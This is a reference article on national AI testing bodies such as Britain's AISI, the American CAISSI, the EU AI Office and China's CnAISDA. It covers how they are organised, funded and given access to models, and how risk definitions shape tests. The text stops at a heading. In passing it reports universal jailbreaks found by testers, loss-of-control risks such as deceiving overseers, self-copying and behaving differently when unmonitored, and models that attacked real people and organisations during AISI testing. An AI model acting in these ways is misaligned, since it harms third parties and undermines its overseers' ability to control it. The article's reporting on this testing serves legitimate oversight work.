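# National AI safety testing bodies: how they are organised, and how risk grades decide what gets tested

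## What national AI testing bodies do

A national AI testing body is a government institution, or a network of institutions, that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The best known are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. Governments began to set up such bodies in 2023, and about fifteen now exist.

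National testing bodies concentrate on frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, repair a program and answer a chemistry question, so testers cannot infer its dangers from its intended use, as they might with software that only examines X-rays. Which models count as frontier changes over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but would not qualify today. In the autumn of 2026, frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before its public release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, and was testing Gemini 4 Argon in October, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

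### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers choose the tasks, conditions and scoring beforehand so that someone else could repeat the test. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the British institute's founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, listed four things to look for: abilities that would help an attacker; effects on society, such as biased output or manipulation; the strength of a system's safeguards; and abilities or tendencies that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving the people in charge or copying itself.

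A model can become more capable of harm and harder to misuse at the same time, because its abilities are separate from its safeguards, the measures such as refusals and filters that stop it from giving harmful help. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) contains figures from two years of AISI tests. Models' success on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to about 50 per cent in 2025. Meanwhile, the time AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tried.

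To find out what a model could do for a determined attacker, a tester has to remove or bypass its safeguards. In May 2026 CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) reported that developers often gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

A pre-deployment test is an evaluation made before a model's public release, so the developer can still fix what the testers find. According to a 2026 commentary for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and all of them were gone by the time OpenAI released the model in 2025. The commentary is favourable to AISI throughout.

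Much of what follows concerns two risks. CBRN risk is the risk that AI helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Official definitions of each vary, sometimes enough to change the conclusion about a model.

### Why governments test what developers have already tested

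Large developers evaluate their own models before release and know them better than any outsider does. Governments have given several reasons for repeating this work.

One reason for outside testing is doubt about self-assessment. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology observed that developers shared no common standard of quality or consistency, that most evaluations took place inside the companies, and that nobody outside could verify the results. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, said that AI companies could not "mark their own homework". A developer that finds a serious fault must also delay its own product to fix it, while its competitors carry on. The GPT-5 case partly supports the argument for outside testing, since outside testers found weaknesses that were still open late in the developer's own process. However, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second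 Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Its independence is therefore limited, because it depends on the goodwill of the firms it checks.

Classified knowledge is a better reason for governments to test models, at least for weapons. Judging whether a model's fluent answer about a nerve agent is a usable step or plausible nonsense requires knowing the correct answer, and states classify much of that information, so a company cannot write the marking scheme alone. In the United States, the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) brings in experts from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security and from the National Security Agency, and by May 2026 drew on more than ten agencies, according to NIST. This reason is weaker for loss of control. No government archive records how a model behaves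 when its inputs suggest nobody is monitoring it, and much of the relevant skill is in the companies and in small independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research.

National testing bodies can also offer public accountability, because ministries have to answer to parliaments and companies mostly do not. The British founding paper promised "publicly accountable evaluations". On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asked for an international agreement under which governments and the public learn of the risks and independent experts can check developers, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. American practice has recently moved in the other direction. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press story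 *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Critics quoted in the story fear that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the President might bring the centre more prominence and money.

The need for secrecy also conflicts with the need for accountability, because the more a weapons test relies on classified knowledge, the less of it the public can inspect. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a compromise suggested by Canada's institute, in which evaluators explain their purpose and method openly but withhold sensitive material, such as CBRN questions. Readers could then judge whether the test was sensible, but they could not check the scoring.

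### How the institutes spread, and their changes of name

Britain set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, at the same time, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes these three as technical government institutions with a mandate for advanced AI and no regulatory powers, and counts similar bodies in the EU, Canada, France and Singapore. In 2024 these seven formed an international network with Australia, Kenya and South Korea. By CEPA's count, Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since founded institutes, and India announced one in January 2025. The total is about fifteen, depending on what is included. Kenya joined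 the network before it had given any details of an institute, and the EU's member is an office within a regulator. Germany's institute is among the newest. The government decided to create it on 8 June 2026 (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*), and it began work in Berlin at the end of August.

The testing bodies' names have changed often, which can make older documents confusing. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the government said in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The minister, Peter Kyle, insisted that its work would stay the same, although biased output had been among its evaluation priorities in 2023. In June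 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and that December the international network dropped "safety" from its title. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* explains, and CAISI became CAISSI. The 2026 change was mostly one of vocabulary, but the 2025 changes also signalled what the institutes would look for. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now gives the centre's focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It does not mention loss of control, which AISI has research teams working on.

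### Testing, standards, regulation and research

Most countries keep AI testing, publication of results and standard-setting apart, or give one institution only some of these jobs. People often expect a testing body to act as a regulator, perhaps because some do in other industries. The American road safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national vehicle standards. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News also makes this comparison.

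Besides testing particular models, these bodies help write standards and guidance on how to build or test models in general. The international network completed its first guidance of this kind in July 2026. It advises third-party evaluators, who are independent of both the developer and the state, on matters such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs. The guidance is voluntary, as are the standards that CAISI helps to write for American companies.

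A regulator can make binding demands and punish those who ignore them. The EU's AI Office can require documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. AISI and CAISSI have none of these powers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said in 2023 that the British institute was not a regulator, would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not designate any system as "safe". A headline saying that a model has "passed" AISI's tests is therefore misleading, because AISI does not award passes.

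Finally, testing bodies do research to develop methods and knowledge that outlast any one model. AISI studies how people could keep control of a system that is somewhat misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its makers did not intend. It also gives away its evaluation software, Inspect, which other national institutes use. A body can be excellent at this research and still have little to offer about a model that is about to be released.

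### From definition to decision

A verdict on a model comes at the end of a sequence of steps, and most of this reference follows that sequence:

1. Risk definition: a statement of which harm counts, and under what conditions.
2. Risk level: the step on a scale to which a system belongs under a grading standard, a published method for sorting systems or models by risk.
3. Testing duty: an obligation, legal or voluntary, to carry out or allow a given test at a given time.
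4. Test: the evaluation itself.
5. Comparison: a check of the result against what other institutions found in the same model.
6. Report: what the body tells the developer, the government or the public.
7. Decision: what somebody then does, which may be to release the model, repair it, restrict it or leave things as they are.

In practice, AISI and CAISI test under voluntary agreements, and no law requires a model to be graded for risk before they start. But whoever picks the tests still decides, perhaps without writing it down, which harms count and how much effort each deserves. Someone else usually decides what to do after the tests, as the developer did with GPT-5. In November 2026 AISI wrote to Burnham that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and might not be enough for much more capable systems. He cited the letter before a parliamentary committee and called for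 a G20 accord, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

In a hypothetical case, a country defines chemical risk as a model's ability to give instructions for making any of forty listed substances. A developer submits a model that knows almost nothing about the forty, because the company removed them from its training data. However, the model is extremely good at telling a beginner what went wrong in a failed experiment from a photograph, which would help with substances on the list and off it. The definition doesn't cover that skill, so tests based on it could miss the risk.

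No one makes a mistake after the first step. The grading standard builds on the definition and puts the model on its lowest level, which requires only one short quiz, after release. The testers run the quiz competently, and the model answers 6 of 120 questions correctly. The testing body reports a low chemical risk. Relying on that report, the education ministry installs the model in every university laboratory and asks the developer to switch off the filters that had been annoying students.

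Comparing results with another country's might have helped, whereas a longer quiz on the same forty substances would only have confirmed the low score. Suppose a neighbouring country defines the risk by uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with the model than with a stated alternative, such as web search. Its testers give beginners a harmless practice task, and three times as many succeed with the model as with a search engine. The two governments then hold opposite verdicts on the same model, and officials will probably first suspect a testing error, although both tests were sound. If the neighbour had used the forty-substance definition, the two bodies would have agreed, and their agreement would have seemed to confirm the verdict.

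Later mistakes are easier to correct than a wrong definition. The body can rewrite a misleading report from the same results, and testers can rerun a test they got wrong. A wrong definition leaves the body without any results about the beginner in the laboratory.

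## Choosing between a single agency, a network and a unit inside a regulator

By choosing the form of its testing body, a government largely decides who writes the risk definition. Britain put its institute inside a ministry, the United States put one inside a standards institute, and the European Union gave the work to a regulator. China, France and Canada linked existing institutions. The choice also affects whom the testers work for, who can dismiss their director, which secrets they may see and whose name appears on a verdict.

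### Britain: a directorate in a ministry

AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so its staff are civil servants and a cabinet minister answers for them in Parliament. Ministers could create it quickly because they did so without an Act of Parliament. It started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, according to a Carnegie Endowment study of its Chinese counterpart, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

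In its annual report for the year to March 2026, DSIT (2026) told Parliament that AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. AISI pays less than the companies whose models it tests, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top engineers into government and regard those engineers as its most critical asset.

The government's Budget of October 2026 gave AISI another £120 million, which AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* had reported a few days earlier. Neither AFP nor the trade press said what period the money covers, so it can't simply be added to the annual figure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists the same Budget's funding for new, related bodies: £165 million for a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, £70 million for a centre on software vulnerabilities at the National Cyber Security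 Centre, and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

Britain began with one institution and is now dividing the work. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network a month after AISI tested the underlying model, AISI would hold the test results, the agentic unit would investigate, and the cyber centre would deal with the flaw that let the agent in. Ministers would have to decide which body speaks for the government about the model.

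The main weakness of a directorate is that it does what the minister wants. AISI's change of name and priorities in 2025 needed only an announcement. Another weakness is that AISI depends on American companies for most of the models it tests. In the autumn of 2026 the White House asked those companies to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access resumed after 17 days.

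### The United States: a centre inside a standards institute

CAISSI is part of NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. NIST suits voluntary testing because it measures products and doesn't punish their makers. Since 2017 it has tested facial recognition algorithms that developers submit voluntarily, and ranked them by how accurately they identify people of different sex, age and racial background. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), a think-tank commentary, cited this as the example to follow in testing general-purpose AI. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the centre in August 2024, and more than 280 organisations joined a consortium to advise it.

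The centre, however, gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). At the exchange rate Singer and colleagues used, the extra £120 million for AISI equals about sixteen years of the centre's funding.

It has also kept losing its leaders. The founding director resigned soon after President Trump returned to office in 2025. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Department of Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, in April 2026, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still being hired. A Commerce official said only that the department had decided on a different direction. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns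 Grow* reported that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign, and that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Fall, who had served in the Energy Department in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). MeriTalk reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head. He was still doing both jobs in November.

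In June 2026 officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration put a new executive order into effect, according to the Hindustan Times. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The White House also made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, and left the centre out of the section on AI threats in a national-security memo. The centre went on testing models for other agencies. OpenAI defended it in talks with the administration, which suggests that developers found its tests useful, and might also mean that they preferred a small civilian tester to the security agencies.

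Placing the testing body inside NIST, a standards institute, protected it less than the institute's reputation had suggested. NIST's neutrality made companies willing to take part, but it did not protect the testing body from a rival office with better access to the President.

The best argument for the centre's informal reporting line to the White House, which the Associated Press learned of from two former officials, is that it could help the centre get cooperation from other agencies. A serious weapons test needs people and data from the defence, energy and intelligence agencies, which will respond faster to the White House than to a standards institute. Those who expect the line to bring the centre prominence and money have a point about prominence. In October Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House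 accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. It is led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff. A centre with no line to these people can easily be left out of policy memos.

The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the centre's budget. The centre has so far lost a director and its publications through White House involvement, but in November its funding was still $10 million. An informal line also leaves no record of who asked for what. If a report on a politically favoured company's model was milder than the testers expected, outsiders could not find out why.

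### The European Union: a unit of a regulator

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy. It mainly enforces the EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, and it can demand documents and impose fines. In 2025 it had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and people who run research and innovation programmes, and only one of its units deals with AI safety. The Office buys much of its testing ability from outside. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for contracts together worth about €9 million to help it assess models, with separate lots for CBRN risk and loss of control.

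A testing unit inside a regulator is attractive because the regulator can act on a bad result. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for overseeing AI by asking whether outsiders can see what the overseen party does, make it justify itself and penalise it. Rost rated the American regime for AI medical devices highest, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews devices before sale, holds public advisory meetings and can order recalls. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, and most of the devices are narrow programs that reviewers can still understand. By the same test, AISI and CAISSI can do something to let outsiders see what developers do, but very little to make developers justify themselves or to penalise them. The AI Office has powers on paper to do all three.

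When the tester sits inside a regulator, a developer that could be fined over a result has good reason to show it only what the law requires. Developers have voluntarily given CAISSI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, but they would probably be less willing to give them to an enforcement agency. The office also has to gather evidence it can defend in court, which takes longer than privately telling a company that something looks wrong. The Commission has no weapons laboratories or intelligence service to supply the classified part of a weapons test, so it has to ask member states for help.

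A regulator may therefore fail by completing thorough files on models months after the public has started using them. The office began work too recently for anyone to know whether this will happen.

### France and Canada: networks around a government core

France announced its National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) in January 2025 without creating a new legal entity. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the Prime Minister, steers it with a directorate of the economy ministry. Its members are the state cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and a government office of data scientists who help regulators examine digital platforms.

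Canada set up its institute, CAISI, in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The American centre later used the same acronym. Canada's industry ministry runs the institute. CIFAR, a research charity, funds academics to work on questions they choose, and the National Research Council carries out projects for the government.

Both countries took part in a joint test of AI agents that the international network ran in 2025, so some members of their national networks can carry out an evaluation. That exercise doesn't show that either national network could test an unreleased frontier model alone, which is much harder than running a shared protocol. They may not be trying to do so. Singer and colleagues point out that France, like India, announced its institute without mentioning that advanced AI might be difficult to control.

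Networks of this kind tend to fail without an obvious breakdown. Each member already had its own director, budget and duties before the network existed, so the shared work gets whatever time is left over. For example, a laboratory that tested medical devices before joining keeps spending its time on them.

### China: a network that represents

China's counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 beside the AI summit in Paris. Eight institutions belong to it:

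- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
- two bodies linked to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: the China Center for Information Industry Development, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)

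Two institutes with similar names opened in Beijing and Shanghai in 2024 but are not members of China's coalition, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Several groups had been competing to become the national institute, and Singer and colleagues think a coalition spared the government from picking a winner.

Tsinghua University coordinates the association, to the extent that anyone does. The association uses the university's address and telephone number. At its launch, it listed ten experts without stating their roles and named no director. The best known of them are Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, introduced the association internationally.

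The association, CnAISDA, describes itself as representing China in dialogue with AI safety institutions abroad, but it is a little less clear whether it represents the Chinese state. Fu Ying said it had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Neither statement makes it part of any ministry, so a foreign institute that reaches an understanding with CnAISDA can't be sure which part of the government, if any, will treat it as binding.

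In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found that the association was not built to test frontier models independently and appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports. The AI Frontiers article reaches the same conclusion and calls the association more of an "engagement platform" than a supervision system, but it is by the same researchers, so it is not independent confirmation.

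Not much seems to have changed since. In July 2026 the association held a closed evening meeting in Shanghai on evaluation and standards for more than 70 Chinese and foreign participants. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua centres. Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated evaluation, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a scheme for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is. This account comes from the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). The institute is part of Tsinghua and would have had good reason to mention a test by the association, but it describes only technical work by members.

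Some of those members do test models. CAICT invited companies to register for a round of assessments in June and July 2026 that ends in certificates. In 2025 it sorted 15 models from three companies into risk levels and put two in the highest, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT's reports don't name most of the models it tests. The Shanghai laboratory, working with the consultancy Concordia AI, has used AISI's Inspect software to run evaluations of frontier risks, including CBRN weapons and strategic deception, and has published them. By July 2026 the authorities had also begun building a state-led benchmark for problems such as data leaks and false statements by models, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026).

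China therefore has testers, but CnAISDA has no evident power to decide what they test or to interpret their combined results. Developers face little pressure to fill the gap in public. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models, or 3.6 per cent, that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reported that only nine models had results at or before launch. These figures show that a national network of eight eminent institutions has not made it normal to publish test results, but not that China does worse than the United States, because the companies may have run private tests and SemiAnalysis gave no figure for American developers.

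#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has since founded a much larger body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is easily confused with a testing network. It is an intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon afterwards.

WAICO has a council of members that takes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the organisation's three priorities in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026): helping developing countries build AI skills and get access to the technology, matching supply with demand for AI projects, and supporting the UN's work. Model testing is not among them, but the council may set up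 working groups, so testing could come later. One expert consulted by CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, thought WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged more rigorous tests of Chinese and other models.

For now, WAICO adds diplomatic weight but no testers. It also includes few of the countries that do the testing. Of the ten founding members of the international network of testing bodies, only Kenya has joined.

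### How the forms compare

A network is the quickest way to bring in famous scientists. CnAISDA had a Turing Award winner on the day it opened, without having to offer him a salary. But the experts keep their old jobs, and for pre-deployment tests, being available at short notice matters more than eminence. If a developer offers an unreleased model for ten days, a professor with students and a laboratory often can't drop everything else to test it, whereas AISI's managers can move twenty engineers on to it the next morning.

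Access to secrets depends less on a body's form than on which institution is at its centre. A defence secretariat runs France's network, and a cybersecurity agency is a member. China's network has a university, Tsinghua, as its hub. Much of Tsinghua's value to the association lies in its foreign partnerships, which make it less suitable for holding secrets such as a list of nerve agent precursors. CAISSI, though tiny, can draw on classified knowledge through the TRAINS Taskforce. A network also has more sites to protect. Some tests require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so if eight institutions share them, a thief could steal the model from any of the eight.

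None of the four forms makes a tester independent of politicians. AISI answers to a minister, and the AI Office answers to the Commission, which wants Europe's AI industry to be successful as well as safe. DigiChina observes that every member of CnAISDA is subject to state supervision. A regulator probably has the most protection, since the law obliges it to act and a company or a parliament can cite that law.

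Networks have a problem with independence from industry that a single agency can avoid. The Shanghai laboratory both builds and tests large models. CAICT works with an industry alliance to recruit companies, which may help explain why it rarely names the models that do badly. AISI and CAISI build no rival models, but they lose their access if developers stop cooperating, which must make it slightly harder to write a harsh report.

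A network offers better continuity in one sense. CnAISDA has no director whose dismissal could cripple it. Rost found something similar in American criminal courts, where states choose their own software for predicting reoffending. No single failure could bring down the whole system, but no institution was monitoring all of it either. CAISSI is more vulnerable because it is a small office with one leader, and in 2026 it lost its leader twice in three months.

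The forms differ most clearly in who is responsible for a verdict. When AISI reports on a model, it is plainly responsible for the judgement. In a network such as CnAISDA, two members could reach different verdicts. For example, CAICT might give a Chinese model a low risk level while the Shanghai laboratory finds that it helps beginners with pathogens. Both results could be sound, since the two use different tests, but CnAISDA has no visible procedure for choosing between them. A foreign government asking for China's view of the model would get two answers or none.

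A country that wants to assess frontier models itself seems best served by a single body with its own technical staff and formal links to the agencies that hold classified information. The evidence is thin, because there are only a handful of cases and CAISI's troubles come at least as much from money and politics as from its place inside NIST. With AISI's budget, the American arrangement might look as good as the British one. A network suits a country that has some good laboratories but can't afford a hundred engineers, or one that mainly wants a seat at international meetings. It is less suitable as a permanent solution for a country whose own companies build frontier models.

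### Proposals for reform

Most American proposals leave the centre where it is and aim to make it larger and less vulnerable to outside pressure. Brookings argued in March 2025 that Congress should establish it permanently by law, with adequate funding and well-paid, nonpartisan technical staff. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who led the House task force on AI, had already promised a bill to do this.

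The most detailed plan is "CAISI+", which the Federation of American Scientists published as *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. Its main elements are:

- $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, which is seven to fifteen times the present budget
- 80 to 150 technical staff, with special hiring powers and higher pay
- separate directorates for evaluations, emergency response and research
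- a secure computing facility with no connection to outside networks, able to withstand attack by a hostile state
- a legal mandate for five years, a review by Congress's audit office after three, and a scientific review by the National Academies

The federation cites an estimate that the computing facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips for evaluation, compared with the 16,000 used to train a single Meta model. The main expense is security, and secure facilities take a long time to build. According to the federation, a centre that lacked one could not hold a model's weights without an unacceptable risk of theft, and could not run some of the most important tests.

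The federation also wants the law to make the director the President's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to put warnings into the President's daily intelligence briefing and to call emergency meetings of senior security officials. So supporters of a stronger centre want closeness to the White House too, but on terms set by law and with annual reports to Congress as a counterweight. That is much better than the informal arrangement of 2026, though an adviser who sees the President often may still learn which warnings the President welcomes.

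The plan's five-year legal mandate wouldn't guarantee five years of money, because Congress authorises programmes and funds them in separate decisions. The federation also doesn't settle whether the centre should have any power to demand models, and asks the White House to study the question. Some people in the administration's circle would oppose a bigger centre. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, whichever office is in charge.

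In Britain the debate is about what AISI should do besides testing new models, now that its access to them looks less certain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help to build a private testing industry. AISI would set the requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify the firms that meet them. This would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate, and they warn against stretching its technical staff too far. Once AISI's standards decide which firms get contracts, it would also start to face the kind of opposition regulators face, without having their powers.

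### What the statute has to settle

A government that founds a testing body by law can avoid several of these failures, but only if the text answers some awkward questions.

1. Who appoints the director, for how long, and on what grounds may anyone dismiss them? A fixed term with stated grounds for removal would have made the events of April 2026 much harder to bring about.

2. Who may give the body instructions? Ministers will always want some say over its priorities. The law can require them to put their instructions in writing and send a copy to parliament, and it can separate instructions about what to test from instructions about what to conclude. It should also name whoever may hold back a report.

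3. Does the body test models, or coordinate others who do? If it is a network, the law has to name the member that signs the verdict and say what happens when two members disagree.

4. Which risks must it cover? A list in the statute protects an unfashionable risk, such as loss of control, from a minister who finds it far-fetched. The same list will be out of date within a few years, so somebody needs the power to add to it, preferably without an equal power to remove things.

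5. How will it pay people, and from what? Ordinary civil service pay will not attract enough people who could work at a frontier developer. Money for several years at a time lets the body make job offers that last longer than the next budget.

6. Where will it keep model weights and classified material, and who clears the staff to see them? If the answer is another ministry's building, that ministry can stop the tests by changing the locks.

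7. What may it accept from developers? Free computing time, staff on loan and joint research are all useful, and all make it harder to deliver bad news. The law should also say how soon a tester may go to work for a company whose model they have assessed.

8. Where does its job end? If another unit investigates incidents and a third handles biological threats, the law needs to say which of them tells the government that a model is too dangerous to release, and whether the others have to hand over what they know.

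## Getting access to models before release

Even a testing body with a budget and a legal mandate cannot test an unreleased model until the developer provides access. Developers keep these models on their own servers, and few countries have laws requiring them to give anyone access. The terms developers set therefore determine much of what testers can learn about a model.

### What a tester needs

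Testers need a model very close to the one the public will get, because developers keep training a model until shortly before release and late training can add abilities. AISI's hardest hacking test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break in, while the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished. If AISI had received the older model as a stand-in for the newer one, it would have badly underestimated the danger.

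Testers also need time. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts on the same network, and the median run took about 15 hours. The attempts would take more than a week one after another, so a tester with a two-day window needs permission to run many copies at once. Building the test took AISI five months, longer than any access window. Testing with volunteers whether a model helps beginners do better in a laboratory can also take weeks, so testers with a short window are more likely to use quizzes, which can miss uplift altogether. Even in the Zero Energy test, AISI thought the models could probably do more than it had seen.

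Testers need safeguards disabled for some of their work, because safeguards hide what a model could do for an attacker. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the AI Security Institute (AISI) ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use, with safeguards on. Testers also need the ordinary version to find weaknesses in the safeguards themselves, as AISI did with GPT-5. They should ask exactly what the developer has switched off, because a model trained to refuse some requests may still do so after its external filters are removed.

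Testers who do not know how a model was trained can misread an accurate score. A high score may mean that the model saw the questions in training, and a low one may mean that the developer deleted a subject from the training data but left related skills intact, as in the hypothetical case of the forty listed substances. Loss-of-control tests are even more exposed to this problem. If a developer has trained a model to behave well in scenarios about deception, its good behaviour in similar scenarios is weak evidence, and usually only the developer knows about that training. The developer's earlier test results also help, by showing outsiders where something odd has already turned up.

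Secure handling protects the developer's model from theft and the government's test questions from leaks. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the company's staff may be able to read what the testers type, so the testers leave out anything classified, including the most informative questions about weapons.

Testers also have to contain the model. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organisations during AISI's tests. Cutting off the internet would prevent most such accidents, but testers then couldn't see what an agent does when it can reach the outside world.

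### Voluntary agreements

AISI gets models by asking developers for them, and it has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For a while these worked very well. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release in 2026, AISI was the only body outside the United States to get access, and it published an evaluation within a week, according to CEPA. On 16 June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and its sister model Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

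Outsiders can't easily tell when such an arrangement stops working. In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models under test, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That answer protects commercial secrets, but it would also hide a company's refusal to give access.

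The American centre's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, were also voluntary. On 5 May 2026, while it was still called CAISI, it signed others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* lists the main terms. Government evaluators may test models before and after release, developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. These terms are close to what a tester needs, except that the company decides whether to supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

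According to the summary, the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives. Either party can therefore reopen a voluntary agreement, and a new government can change its purpose as easily as a company can lose interest.

Companies have reasons to sign. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that companies could not carry out national-security evaluations alone, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The same article quotes a criticism by Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, that CAISI would have to publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with". Without that information, a company can sign in good faith and provide a model unsuited to the test, such as one that still refuses every question about pathogens.

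### The American framework

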